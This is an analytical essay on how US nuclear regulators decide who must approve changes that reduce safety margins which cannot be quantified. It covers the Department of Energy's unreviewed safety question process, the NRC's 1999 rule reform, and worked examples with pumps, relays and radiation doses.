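# Governing reductions in safety margins that cannot be quantified

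## What a safety margin is and when it has no number

A safety margin is the distance between the worst condition that the operator of a hazardous system expects and the worst condition known to be safe. Nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft depend on these margins because calculations can be wrong and materials, weather and people vary. Engineers can express some margins in pounds or units of pressure. Other margins have no agreed numerical value, though people rely on them just as much, and operators eventually want to make changes that reduce them. Regulators differ on who must review such a change and what should trigger the review.

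A plant might have two emergency cooling pumps in separate rooms, either of which can do the whole job. To save space, the operator proposes moving one pump in beside the other. This would make the plant less safe, because a fire or a burst pipe in the shared room could stop both pumps, but how much less safe is much harder to say. If each pump independently fails to start once in 100 demands, both fail together about once in 10,000. The move adds the chance that an event in the shared room has disabled both pumps when the plant needs them. If that chance is one in 100,000, the risk of losing both pumps rises by a tenth. If it is one in 1,000, the risk is eleven times what it was. Thirty years without a fire in that room would be compatible with either figure, so the operator could not use that record to choose between them.

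### The two ends of a margin

The term "margin of safety" went undefined for a long time. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed civil reactors, used it in its 1968 rule on plant changes without saying what it meant. By 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its successor as licensing body, was acknowledging that people interpreted the term in different ways, according to the US Department of Energy's account in the Federal Register (2018). The department had borrowed the term for its own rule governing the contractors who run its nuclear facilities. That rule was even less detailed, requiring approval if "a margin of safety could be reduced", and it also left the term undefined.

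The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2013), a lightly edited reissue of a 2010 guide, defines a margin as the range between two conditions. The first is the most adverse condition that safety analysts estimate or calculate for an upset or a family of related upsets. The second is the worst value known to be safe "from an engineering perspective". This value should lie near the condition at which some protective action starts, such as a relief valve opening. It is not the breaking point, so there may well be further strength beyond it that the margin leaves out.

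The Department of Energy removed the margin criterion from its rule in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) and replaced the guide two years later, so the definition is no longer in official use. It is still a good place to start because it shows what is needed to put a number on a margin.

The clearest worked case comes from Beaulieu (2013), in *Margin of Safety Definition and Examples used in Safety Basis Documents*. Beaulieu managed safety documentation for a contractor in Nevada, and his example is a building in which people handle explosives. A written limit allows 423 pounds of explosive in the building. The designers applied a safety factor of 1.5, so the structure should contain a blast from about 635 pounds (423 × 1.5). Engineers define the factor of safety as the ultimate load divided by the allowable load, and the margin of safety as that factor minus one:

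factor of safety = 635 / 423 ≈ 1.5

margin of safety = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5

With these figures, a reviewer can calculate the size of a change in the margin as well as its direction. If the operator asked to raise the limit to 500 pounds, the factor would fall to 635/500, or 1.27, and the margin to 0.27, a little over half its original value. People could then argue about whether that is enough.

Even in this simple case, the arithmetic is exact but the resulting margin of 0.5 describes the building less exactly. The textbook formula measures the margin up to the load that is just sufficient to cause failure, whereas the department's definition measures it only up to a lower value known to be safe. Beaulieu quotes the definition but calculates with the formula. The factor of 1.5 is also a choice, which he says engineers make with several uncertainties in mind, including how heavy the load will be,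 how strong the material is and how well the stress analysis connects the two.

Still, the margin can be calculated here because the example has a load, a capacity, and one scale (pounds of explosive) on which to compare them. If any of the three were missing, the calculation would be impossible.

### Margins that resist the calculation

Some margins are built into a method or an assumption, and no document states them as a limit. In 2010 the Department of Energy called these implicit margins and gave as examples the conditions for accepting a computer code, a method or an industry practice. Worst-case starting conditions, pessimistic modelling and allowances for instrument drift also provide implicit margins.

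Another of Beaulieu's examples can show how such a margin disappears. A reactor normally runs at 300 pounds per square inch (psi). Automatic devices keep the pressure in an upset below 400, and the safety limit is 450, so the stated margin is 50 psi. The designers of the relief valve have to show that the pressure stays below 400 in an upset, and they make some pessimistic assumptions in that calculation. Suppose they assume that the valve opens late, and calculate a peak of 390. The real peak would be lower, perhaps 370 or perhaps 330. Some years later a more realistic computer model gives 350 for the same upset, and the operator runs the reactor harder until the calculated peak is back at 390. The reactor still meets every written limit and the stated margin is still 50 psi, but part of the extra margin that the pessimistic assumption provided is gone. The missing figure here is the load.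 The analysts deliberately exaggerated the worst condition because they had no trustworthy figure for the true one.

For such cases, the department advised that it may be enough to establish which way the margin moves. In this direction-only test, a reviewer asks whether a change lowers a margin but not by how much. Beaulieu thought analysts should not leave margins implicit at all.

The two pumps provide a different kind of margin, which comes from how the system is arranged. Redundancy means having more than one component able to do a job. Independence means that no single event can disable them all, and diversity means that the components differ in design, so they are unlikely to share a flaw. The Department of Energy listed redundancy and independence, along with conservative assumptions, among the things that safety margins generally include. Engineers can count the pumps and name the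 loads, such as fire, flood, an earthquake or a wiring fault common to both. But they have no measure of capacity, which here would be how much shared trouble the pumps can withstand and still work as independent backups. Moving both pumps into one room reduces that unmeasured capacity, even though there are still two pumps.

A measure called risk achievement worth partly answers this. It is the factor by which the calculated risk of an accident rises if one assumes that a given item has failed. Beaulieu quotes 1998 guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff thought that, for a set of nominally identical pumps, applying this measure to a failure of the whole set at once gives a reasonable estimate of the margin the pumps contribute. The estimate is useful for deciding which equipment deserves most care, but it measures the pumps' contribution as a group. To find out how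 much moving the pumps into one room reduces the margin, someone still has to estimate how much more likely a joint failure becomes, which was the original unknown.

Training, staffing and inspection are even harder to quantify. An operator's commitments about how it organises, staffs, checks or trains its work are programmatic limits rather than physical ones, and they are part of what makes a facility acceptable. The Department of Energy's rule, as reproduced by FindLaw (current to January 2025), expressly includes "safety management programs" among the controls on a facility's hazards. These programs cover topics such as personnel training, maintenance of safety systems, emergency preparedness and fire protection.

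If an operator cuts simulator training from ten days a year to six, anyone can check the figures. But days of training are not a load or a capacity, and no accepted scale converts them into the chance that a control-room crew misreads an alarm. In 2010 the Department of Energy gave instructions to judge reductions by physical parameters or conditions that people can observe or calculate, which is of little help with a training course. Beaulieu thought that no margin of safety applies to such programmes at all.

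Sometimes it is unclear even whether a change raises or lowers a margin. The department listed running safety equipment more often and subjecting it to more tests, or more severe ones, among the changes that might make it less reliable. Testing finds faults but also causes wear, so an operator who proposes to test a pump quarterly instead of monthly may be lowering a margin or raising one. Nobody can apply a direction-only test without knowing how that pump tends to fail.

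### Who may approve a change

Regulators cannot approve every minor change, so they leave some decisions to operators. Who decides depends on the safety basis, which is the set of approved analyses, limits and controls on which permission to operate rests. An operator may generally make changes on its own authority if they stay within the safety basis. A review trigger is a condition under which a regulator or another reviewer, rather than the operator, must decide on a change.

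In American nuclear practice, a change or discovery that falls outside what the regulator has already accepted is called an unreviewed safety question. The Department of Energy explained that the process determines who gives final approval, not whether the change is safe, although the name suggests possible danger. The operator's engineers should already have satisfied themselves in a separate analysis that the change is safe. Even if they have shown this convincingly, they must still send the change to the department if it goes beyond what the department has approved.

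A proposed change at one of the department's facilities must go to the department if it alters one of the written technical limits. Otherwise the operator screens it, which means quickly deciding whether it needs a full evaluation. Under the 2010 guide, screening was a go/no-go step that could take minutes, and staff were supposed to move to the full evaluation if they caught themselves weighing probabilities and consequences. The current version, the Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), reduces screening to three questions: whether the change alters the facility as the safety analysis describes it, whether it alters the procedures described there, and whether it is a test or experiment that the analysis does not describe. A "yes" to any of these requires the full evaluation.

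In that evaluation, a qualified employee asks whether the change could make an accident or an equipment malfunction more likely or more harmful, or create a new type of either. Until the rule changed in 2020, the employee also asked whether the change could reduce a margin of safety. Here too, if the answer to any question is yes, the change goes to the department.

The pump move would need review beyond screening, assuming that the safety analysis describes two rooms. Both editions of the guide list reduced redundancy or independence as a way of making safety equipment less reliable. Under the 2010 edition, a "yes" on that point indicated an unreviewed safety question. Under the 2022 edition, it indicates a potential one, and the operator must first judge whether the increase in the likelihood of malfunction is "discernible". When nobody knows the size of a change, that judgment could determine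 who reviews it.

The operator does most of this sorting. The Department of Energy approves the sorting procedure in advance, can declare an unreviewed safety question itself, and receives a yearly summary of the full evaluations. The summary need not include changes that the operator screened out. The department calls training for screeners essential because a mistake at that step could let a change bypass the full evaluation.

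A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because its premises are explicit, a reviewer can ask which of them a proposed change would weaken.

A safeguard is a measure an AI developer relies on to prevent serious harm from a model. A frontier safety framework is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. AI safeguards too can have margins that nobody knows how to measure.

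### Five views and what divides them

One view is that operators should submit every visible reduction in an unquantified margin to the regulator, however small it looks. A narrower view is that a change needs approval only if it reduces a margin against a written limit, and that the operator can decide the rest. A third is that the operator should estimate the risk, even if only roughly, and judge the change by the result. A fourth puts less weight on approving individual changes and more on whether the operator's programmes work, so an operator may rearrange its training as long as its crews remain competent. A fifth is that the operator must justify the change, and that the depth of the review should depend on how much harm could follow if the justification is wrong.

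People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as how much delay a small gain in safety is worth. But much of the dispute is about two questions of fact, which are whether operators recognise reductions correctly and whether small reductions add up unnoticed. If operators do recognise reductions correctly, a regulator can safely leave the sorting to them, but if they often miss reductions or talk themselves out of seeing them, those reductions will escape every rule that begins with the operator's own judgement. Small reductions could add up unnoticed because the safety analysis is updated after each change. Once an operator has moved the pumps, the updated analysis describes two pumps in one room, and whoever evaluates the next change to that room will compare it with that arrangement rather than the original one.

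## First view: any visible reduction goes to the regulator

On this view, an operator needs the regulator's approval for every visible reduction in an unquantified margin, because nobody can know how small the reduction is.

Suppose two instruments monitor the same tank on separate power supplies, and an engineer connects both to one supply. Anyone who reads the wiring diagram can tell that the instruments have become less independent, but nobody can tell how much less. If the operator has to report only "significant" reductions, it must guess the size of this one. The guess would come from people who want the change to go ahead, and the regulator could not check it. Reporting only the direction of the change would avoid the guess, because the operator knows the direction.

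Supporters also argue that whoever accepted the original risk should decide whether to accept more. The regulator approved the facility and accepted its remaining risk on the understanding that the instruments had separate supplies. If the operator then approves a shared supply, it accepts extra risk on behalf of workers and neighbours without asking the body that acts for them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees the US Department of Energy's weapons sites, described this division of responsibility in *Board Comments on 10 CFR 830 Revision* (2018). Contractors run the sites, but the government owns them and its officials have a legal duty to protect health. The board wrote that officials can delegate this responsibility but that it is "never ceded".

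Someone can hold this view and still expect the regulator to approve nearly everything it receives.

### How a change moves through the process

The Department of Energy's *Administrative Changes to DOE G 424.1-1B* (2013), the 2010 guide with a few edits, is the fullest working version of this view. The guide advised on how to follow a binding rule. The operators here are the department's contractors.

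Four situations bring a contractor into the process: a change to the facility, a change to its procedures, a test or experiment that the safety analysis does not describe, and a discovery that the analysis may be wrong. The department interpreted these broadly, concluding that "virtually no change can be ignored". Changes to equipment with no safety role count, because that equipment can damage equipment that has one. A contractor might install something without earthquake bracing above a safety component built to survive an earthquake. Temporary changes also count, such as cutting off water to a fire protection system during other work.

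The process is slightly different when someone discovers a reduction instead of proposing one. The contractor first makes the facility safe and notifies the department, then evaluates the existing condition as if it were a proposed change. If the contractor has restricted operations in the meantime, it must send the department a written safety evaluation before lifting the restrictions. A margin found to be smaller than the analysis assumed is therefore treated much like one that someone plans to reduce.

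For planned changes, the next step is screening, which the department wanted to keep free of judgement. Its example of a bad screening question was whether a change significantly harms equipment's ability to perform its safety functions. To answer, the screener would have to find out what those functions are, whether the change could impair them and how seriously. The result would depend heavily on who did the screening. The department preferred the simpler question of whether the safety basis mentions the equipment at all.

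Some contractors argued that if the safety analysis did not mention an item, they should be free to change it without further evaluation. The department disagreed. That argument holds only if the analyses are complete, and the department knew that their quality varied widely between sites.

The 2010 guide divided the full evaluation into seven questions, six about accidents and equipment malfunctions and one about margins of safety.

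One person writes the answers, someone who did not help write them checks the work, and a line manager approves the result. The checker may belong to the same organisation. The written reasons must be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to reach the same conclusion, which matters because evaluators often rely on experience and engineering knowledge rather than models or data.

If any of the seven answers is "yes", the finding is positive and the change goes to the department. Otherwise, the finding is negative and the contractor can approve the change itself.

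### What a positive finding means

A positive finding determines only who decides on a change, so even a change that makes a facility safer can receive one. This is clearest in how the department treats changes that come with extra protection. Suppose a contractor wants to store more of a hazardous material and will add a sprinkler system. The facility might end up at least as safe as before, but the finding should still be positive, because without the sprinklers the risk would rise. The department wanted to confirm for itself that the new protection was adequate, that the safety basis included it, and that the contractor had classified the hardware correctly so that it would be properly maintained.

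Another example comes from Sandia's *USQDs* (2010), a set of slides for training staff at a national laboratory. (USQDs are unreviewed safety question determinations, the department's name for full evaluations.) In one exercise, a facility wants to remove all its remaining radioactive material in a single move. The load would be 15 per cent larger than the largest in the hazard analysis, but the move would eliminate the hazard. Sandia left the answer to the trainees. Elsewhere in the slides, it taught that having more material available for release could increase the consequences of an accident, so the finding would presumably be positive. The move would then need the department's approval, even though it would make the facility permanently safer.

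### Judging a margin by its direction

To answer the question about margins, an evaluator first reads the written explanation of the relevant limit. If it doesn't identify a margin, the evaluator searches the rest of the safety basis. Implicit margins count, and for these the direction-only test may be enough. Thinning the wall of a pressure vessel, for example, probably lowers safety. The evaluator compares the facility with and without the change, and also considers its condition during the work.

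The question could reveal losses that calculations miss. The Department of Energy described a change that would make a safety valve fail closed, where the analysis had assumed it would fail open. The calculated consequences of an accident might be no worse, but the designers had preferred that the valve fail open, and the department wanted evaluators to consider whether the change reduced a margin.

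Whether a change reduces the margin depends on where the margin is measured from, as another exercise from Sandia shows. A piping system has a design pressure of 100 psi, and a change raises the peak pressure in an accident from 93 to 97 psi. If the safety analysis gives 93 as the maximum, the margin has fallen. If the analysis states only that the pressure will stay at or below 98, Sandia's answer was that the margin has not fallen. In both cases, the peak pressure moves 4 psi closer to the design pressure. This fits the argument about who accepted the risk, since a regulator who approved 98 has already accepted 97. But a contractor who writes looser limits into the analysis will also have fewer reductions to report later.

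The Department of Energy did not allow contractors to ignore increases in risk below some figure, such as 10 per cent. Its rule covered any change that could increase the probability or consequences of an accident, so a contractor who relied on a tolerance would be conceding that there was an increase. The department also distrusted the calculations. When the results of an accident analysis are highly uncertain, a difference between two results may come from the method rather than the facility, and a contractor could adjust the assumptions until the increase fell within the tolerance. The department did not think a tolerance would save work, because calculating an increase takes more effort than the evaluation requires. It also worried that many increases within the tolerance could add up over the years.

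### Where the test runs into trouble

The direction-only test is compatible with the department's instruction to judge margins by what people can observe or calculate when the loss is physical. An evaluator can observe that two instruments share a power supply, or measure how fast a relay acts, without knowing how either one affects the risk.

The two instructions are much harder to reconcile when the margin comes from how people work. The department still required changes to the procedures behind a training programme to go through the process, but it expected a negative finding as long as the safety basis still described the programme correctly. If the safety basis specifies ten days of simulator training a year, a cut to six makes the description false. If it specifies only that crews will train in a simulator, the description remains true and the contractor can probably approve the cut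 itself, even though the crews lose the same four days. Who reviews the change therefore depends far more on the wording of the safety basis than on whether the change reduces the margin.

The strictness of the first view also depends on what counts as "visible". The department's rule applied if a change "could" reduce a margin, which suggests that doubtful cases should go to the department. Sandia leaned the other way and taught its staff not to count a change as a reduction if it was so small, or its effect so uncertain, that nobody could reasonably conclude that the margin had changed. The department's own guide gave this some support, since it called for increases to be "clearly discernible on a qualitative basis". That is sensible for a well-understood pipe, but large uncertainty is normal with an unquantified margin, so a contractor could use Sandia's instruction to decide many of the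 hardest cases itself.

### The older rule for power reactors

American power reactors operated under a similar rule, which the government introduced in 1962, revised in 1968 and reformed in 1999. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), the proposal that led to the reform, quotes the old wording. An operator needed approval for any change that reduced a margin of safety "as defined in the basis for any technical specification", however small the reduction.

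Technical specifications are limits in the operating licence, and operators always needed approval to change them. The margin clause extended this requirement to changes that weakened the reasoning behind the limits. For example, a licence might require a minimum volume of cooling water, with a basis explaining that this is comfortably more than any accident would use. If a modification increased the amount an accident would use, the plant would still comply with the limit, but the operator would need approval because the margin that justified the limit would be smaller.

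The clause covered fewer margins than the Department of Energy's question did. The commission listed redundancy, independence and conservative computer modelling among the sources of margin in a plant, but said that the clause did not cover all of that margin. An operator who put two instruments on one power supply might therefore have reduced a margin that was not mentioned in the basis for any technical specification. The change could still have needed approval under another part of the rule, which applied if the probability of an equipment malfunction "may be increased".

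### A slower relay

Suppose a Department of Energy facility has a heated tank of radioactive liquid. When the pressure gets too high, a sensor trips a relay, which switches off the heater. The manufacturer has stopped making the relay, and the replacement takes longer to act. The safety analysis relies on this system to keep the tank from bursting but doesn't give a reaction time for the relay. Any allowance for delay is therefore an implicit margin.

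The contractor's engineers begin with a separate safety analysis. The tank heats slowly, so they conclude that the new relay will do. A colleague then screens the change. Under the 2010 guide, a contractor could screen out an exact replica, or a part on the facility's list of approved equivalents. The slower relay is neither, and the safety analysis describes the system it belongs to, so the change goes to the full evaluation. The evaluator also considers the installation. With the relay removed, nothing would switch off the heater automatically, so the contractor plans to do the work while the heater is off.

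The evaluator might answer the seven questions like this:

| Could the change… | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| make an analysed accident more likely? | Yes | The heater runs for longer after the sensor trips, so the tank is more likely to burst. |
| make an analysed accident more harmful? | No | The analysis already assumes that a burst releases everything in the tank. |
| make a malfunction of safety equipment more likely? | Yes | The shut-off system performs less well than the one on which the analysis relied. |
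| make such a malfunction more harmful? | No | If either relay fails completely, the heater stays on. |
| create a different type of accident? | No | The analysis already covers a burst tank. |
| create a different type of malfunction? | No | The new relay works in the same way as the old one and can fail in the same ways. |
| reduce a margin of safety? | Yes | The pressure peaks closer to the worst value known to be safe. |

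The finding is positive, although nobody has calculated a pressure. In its training, Sandia used a similar case, replacing an instrument that responds in 1 second with one that takes 10, as an example of a change that could make an accident more likely. Sandia also warned staff that the questions overlap, so one "yes" may well bring others. In this case, the question about margins does not affect the decision, and the department dropped that question in 2020.

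The contractor now sends the change to the department, which could approve it as it stands or ask for the heater to switch off at a lower pressure. If the contractor had proposed the lower pressure itself, the finding would still have been positive, because the lower setting would be an extra protective measure.

The department might never have heard about the relay if an engineer had put the slower model on the list of approved equivalents some years earlier, reasoning that it met every written requirement because the safety analysis gave no reaction time. Review of the change would then have ended at screening.

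### The flood of trivial changes

The main objection is that a rule with no minimum size for reductions will overwhelm the regulator with trivial changes. In 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that too strict a reading of its rule could divert its staff and the operators to reviewing inconsequential changes. It also warned that too high a threshold could let margins erode without review.

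Contractors at some Department of Energy sites routinely submitted every completed evaluation for approval, including the negative ones. The department asked them to reconsider, partly because its reviewers could end up judging how well someone had filled in the form instead of whether the change was safe.

Supporters can reply that most trivial changes never reach a full evaluation. Screening removes spelling corrections, identical replacement parts and new light fittings. A contractor can also ask the department to approve a categorical exclusion, which exempts a whole class of changes from full evaluation. The contractor must show that the answer to all seven questions would be "no" for every credible change in the class.

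EFCOG's *Best Practices in Categorical Exclusions Used in Implementing the USQ Process* shows how contractors used these exemptions. Members of EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, had followed the use of exclusions across the department's sites for about seven years. Their examples cover editorial changes and routine maintenance, with quite careful boundaries. One exclusion covers correcting typing errors but not changing a decimal point or a unit of measurement. Another lets staff reorder the signatures on a form but not the steps in handling a chemical. EFCOG recommended requiring only one qualified person's signature to apply an exclusion. The only measure of success it offered was a statement that its paper had helped to streamline the process, so it is hard to know how much work the exclusions saved.

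Even if exclusions saved a great deal, they would not fully answer the objection, because they are for changes that cannot credibly affect safety, and the slower relay does affect it, if only slightly. Under this view, the operator must make a submission and wait for approval of every such change, and the regulator must spend time on it that could have gone to a larger risk. The delay can also influence the operator's choices. A contractor facing a wait for approval of the slower relay may pay more for a fast one, which is a good result, or may keep the old relay in service for another year, which could be more dangerous if that relay is worn out.

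## Second view: only reductions against a written limit need approval

On this view, the regulator decides in advance which limits matter and writes them down. An operator needs approval to cross or change one of those limits. It can make any other change without approval, even one that visibly reduces some other margin.

Supporters begin by objecting that nobody has defined "margin of safety". If a rule applies whenever a change reduces that margin, two competent engineers can disagree about whether it covers a particular change, and neither can show that the other is wrong. One plant might then send the regulator a change that a neighbouring plant would not. Cautious operators will submit unimportant changes, bolder ones will fail to submit some important ones, and both will spend time interpreting the rule that they could have spent assessing the change.

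Supporters also reply to the argument about who accepted the risk. Suppose a regulator has approved a pressure limit of 100 psi for a reactor building, and the worst accident in the safety analysis produces a peak of 60 psi. A change that raises the peak to 65 psi uses up some of the room below the limit, but the regulator has already judged the building safe at 100. Supporters conclude that the operator may use that room without further approval. In their view, the margin that protects the public lies between 100 psi and the pressure at which the building would fail.

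A written limit can be a commitment rather than a number, such as an operator's commitment to keep two pumps in separate rooms. Anyone can tell whether the operator has kept it. This approach can therefore protect an unquantified margin, as long as someone has written down what must not change.

### How the reactor rule lost its margin criterion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took this approach for power reactors in 1999, when it replaced the margin clause in its old rule. It still believed that operators should not make potentially significant cuts in certain margins without its approval. But a plant has margins at many levels, and the commission did not think all of them were important enough to review. It admitted that it was difficult to specify exactly which ones were, so it looked for criteria that would protect the important margins without using the word "margin".

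The commission had put several options to the public the year before. One would have required approval for any change to the inputs of the analyses behind the technical specifications. The commission rejected this as too restrictive, because every figure in those analyses would in effect have become a licence limit. Another option was to delete the margin criterion and rely on the others. Many commenters wanted this, but the commission refused because technical specifications varied between plants and it was unsure how operators would apply the remaining criteria.

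The commission settled on an approach based on the results of the safety analyses. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, had suggested protecting the limits on a plant's physical barriers. The commission's staff had wanted to protect the capability of every safety system, but had difficulty identifying the relevant capabilities for all of them. The final rule combined the two proposals but was closer to the institute's. Of the 60 organisations and individuals who had commented on the draft, 40 endorsed the institute's comments.

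Under the new criterion, an operator needs approval for a change that would cause "a design basis limit for a fission product barrier" to be "exceeded or altered". Fission products are the radioactive substances that build up in nuclear fuel. In a power reactor, three barriers generally hold them in: the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that contain the cooling water, and the containment building. A design basis limit is the controlling numerical value for a quantity, such as pressure, that determines whether a barrier holds. The commission and the operator set this limit during licensing, typically far enough from failure to give confidence in the barrier.

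The criterion does not allow even small excesses. An operator needs approval even to tighten a barrier limit, because the commission regards any alteration as a fundamental change to the design. But a change that neither exceeds nor alters these limits does not, by the commission's definition, reduce the margin of safety.

In one of the commission's examples, a plant's safety analysis assumes that its emergency pumps will deliver 700 gallons of water a minute to the steam generators after an accident. Tests show that the pumps can now deliver only 500. The operator repeats the analysis by the same method and finds that 500 gallons a minute would keep every barrier within its limits. Provided that no other criterion applies, it can now leave the pumps as they are without asking for approval, though it has to evaluate the change. On the first view, losing more than a quarter of the flow would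 be reason enough to go to the regulator.

To reach this result, the operator must trace a change through the supporting systems to its effect on the barriers. The commission rejected wording that might have limited the evaluation to changes "directly related" to a barrier, because a weaker pump or a blocked cooling line can overheat the fuel without touching it.

The commission kept the phrase "margin of safety" in another rule, which bars it from amending a licence before completing a requested hearing if the amendment involves a "significant reduction in a margin of safety". The commission said that years of use had shown this standard to be workable, which weakens the claim that nobody can apply the phrase. But under that rule the commission makes the judgement itself and only has to recognise significant reductions, whereas the old change rule left evaluators at every plant to recognise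 reductions of any size.

### Margins hidden in methods

Barrier limits would offer little protection if operators could choose how to calculate whether they had met them. In the reactor described earlier, a more realistic computer model lowered the calculated peak pressure from 390 psi to 350 psi, and the operator used the difference to run the reactor harder without changing any written limit.

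The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore added a criterion for methods. An operator needs approval to depart from an evaluation method described in the safety analysis if the method helps to establish the plant's design requirements or to show that the plant can withstand accidents. The operator can change part of a method without approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where "conservative" means closer to the limit. The operator can also switch to a different method that the commission has already approved for the intended use.

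For example, engineers analysing how pipes behave in an earthquake have to assume a figure for damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies away. If an operator raises it from 0.5 per cent to 2 per cent, the calculated stresses fall. The pipes are as strong as before, but the operator needs approval because the analysis has become less pessimistic.

The criterion covers the method, not the facts that go into it. An operator that installs a more accurate instrument can put the smaller error into the existing analysis, because the plant has changed. An operator that keeps the old instrument but stops allowing for its error has changed the method and needs approval.

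This test considers only the direction of a change, and it works better here than it does for training or maintenance. An analyst can run the old and new methods on the same plant conditions and see which result lies further from the limit, without knowing how large the hidden margin was. The operator with the realistic pressure model would need approval because 350 is further from the limit than 390.

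There is an exception if the commission has already approved that model for that type of reactor and accident. The operator could then adopt the model without asking, subject to the conditions of the approval, and use it to evaluate later changes. The extra pessimism in the old model would disappear without anyone at the commission considering how much margin it had provided at that plant.

### How much is minimal?

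The old rule also required approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction. The 1999 rule requires approval only for "more than a minimal increase". The commission explained that the original licensing decisions were never precise enough for tiny increases to matter. Reviewers had sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen once in a plant's life. To test the design, they had generally assumed that equipment would fail, without estimating how likely the failures were.

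For equipment malfunctions, the commission also replaced "probability" with "likelihood", which it thought people more generally understood as a qualitative judgement. It did not want operators to think they had to calculate anything. For accidents, it chose "frequency" to make clear that the concern was how often they would occur.

Operators still needed a way to recognise a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. The commission's clearest answer was that a change counts as more than minimal, and needs approval, if it would invalidate the operator's "specific commitments" to redundancy, diversity or separation. For example, an operator that has committed in its safety analysis to keeping two pumps in separate rooms needs approval to put them in the same room, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a fire. If the analysis mentions two pumps but includes no such commitment,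 the operator has to judge for itself whether the increase is more than minimal.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the commission, agreed in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999) that changes to redundancy or separation should go to the regulator. But it denied that such changes always increase the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally, and it objected to "forcing the outcome of what should be a probability determination". One member, Graham Wallis, could not see what difference the word "likelihood" made, since operators would still have to assess the same thing. He asked whether a minimal increase meant 1 per cent, 10 per cent, or perhaps 1,000 per cent for an item that hardly affects safety.

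The commission's staff had no precise definition of "minimal". Travers (1999), in *Final Rule*, the staff paper that sent the rule to the commissioners, reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute could not offer more definitive guidance than it had already published. This is a problem for a view that objects to undefined triggers, because the commission had replaced one vague phrase in the rule with another. Written commitments avoid the problem where they exist, but elsewhere engineers can still disagree about what "minimal" means, much as they once disagreed about "margin".

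Radiation doses are easier, because they have a scale and a legal limit. An increase in the calculated dose from an accident is minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining distance to the limit:

permitted increase = 0.1 × (legal limit − current calculated dose)

For some accidents, the commission's review guidelines set a lower value, and the new dose must not exceed that either.

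In one of the commission's examples, a fuel-handling accident would give someone at the plant boundary a calculated thyroid dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose). A proposed change would raise this to 65 rem. The legal limit is 300 rem, so the largest increase allowed without approval is 0.1 × (300 − 25), or 27.5 rem. The change would add 40 rem, so the operator needs approval, even though 65 rem is well below the legal limit and also below the guideline of 75 rem.

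In another example, a ventilation change would raise the calculated dose to control-room staff after an accident from 4 rem to 4.5. The limit is 5, so the largest increase allowed without approval is 0.1 × (5 − 4), or 0.1 rem. This operator also needs approval, even though the increase is only half a rem, because the plant starts much closer to the limit.

The Department of Energy had refused to give its contractors a percentage tolerance, partly because they could adjust their assumptions until an increase fell within it. The commission's criterion on methods makes such adjustments harder. If an operator changes the method of calculating a dose in a way that counts as a departure, it needs approval, however small the resulting increase is.

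The committee said that the rationale for the 10 per cent figure "lacks sufficient justification" and asked how the commission would stop frequent use of the allowance from eroding margins. Some members thought this concern was overstated. The commission kept the figure.

### The margin beyond the limit

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made a more basic objection to the barrier criterion. It pointed out that a barrier's margin lies between its design limit and its point of failure. An operator can reduce that margin by raising the limit or by lowering the point of failure, but the criterion covers only the first.

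Its example was a hardened vent, a strong pipe through which operators can release pressure from a containment building. Installing one leaves the building's design limit unchanged. But the vent can open at a pressure below the one at which the building would fail, so the building's capability as a barrier is lower. The committee thought the commission's staff should review such a change before an operator makes it. It proposed that operators also need approval for a "likely reduction" in the distance between a barrier's limit and the point at which it fails.

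The commission did not adopt this wording. In October 1999 it published the criterion that Travers had sent to the commissioners in May, five days before the committee's letter, adding only a reference to the plant's safety analysis. The commission expected its other criteria to deal with changes that weaken a plant's equipment without affecting a barrier limit. A vent might need approval under one of those, for instance if its malfunction could have a result that the safety analysis had not considered.

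The committee's wording would have brought back some of the old uncertainty. Failure points are harder to establish than design limits, and operators would have had to judge whether a distance they might be unable to measure was "likely" to shrink. But the committee's example shows a weakness in the argument that the room below a limit belongs to the operator. That argument assumes the protection beyond the limit stays the same. If the operator can also weaken that protection, the plant can stay within its limit and still be less safe than the regulator thought when it approved the limit.

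### The Department of Energy deletes the question

When the Department of Energy proposed dropping the margin criterion in 2018, it cited the commission's experience and said its own had been similar. It had surveyed a broad range of contractors' evaluations and concluded that the question about margins added no benefit beyond that of the other questions. People who worked with the rule had also told the department that contractors interpreted the criterion subjectively, and that applying it often diverted resources from safety work without making anything safer.

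The slower relay fits this explanation, since two other questions would have sent it to the department anyway. But the department gave no survey figures with it. A survey of past evaluations also could not show how useful the question would have been if the department had explained it better.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) made that point in its reply. According to the board's summary, the department argued that evaluators had rarely found an unreviewed safety question from the margin criterion alone. The board replied that inconsistent interpretations might simply mean the department had never clearly defined how to use the criterion, and it called the relevant passage in the department's guide unclear. It thought a reformulated criterion could still benefit safety.

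The board also called the department's account of the 1999 reform incomplete. When the commission deleted its margin criterion, it considered which margins were important and devised new criteria for them. The board suggested that the department do the same. The history of the reform supports the board, because the commission had rejected the option of deleting the criterion without replacing it.

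The Department of Energy nevertheless removed the criterion in 2020. Its 2022 guide quotes the definition of an unreviewed safety question, which keeps the other criteria but has no equivalent of the commission's criteria on barrier limits and evaluation methods.

The department must still approve any change to a facility's written technical limits, so its rule has moved towards the second view. But the rule lacks the part of the commission's reform that protects margins hidden in calculations. The department once used the example of a safety valve that would fail closed instead of open to show what the margin question could catch. That change would now need approval only if it raised one of the remaining concerns. An evaluator might well count failing closed as a new type of malfunction, but the designers' preference for a valve that fails open is no longer a separate reason to send the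 change to the department.

### Should implicit margins count?

Beaulieu argued for a narrow reading of the margin question five years before the department proposed to delete it. In his view, a margin of safety can exist only between two values of something that the written technical limits control. If the limits do not mention a quantity, no range of its values counts as a margin.

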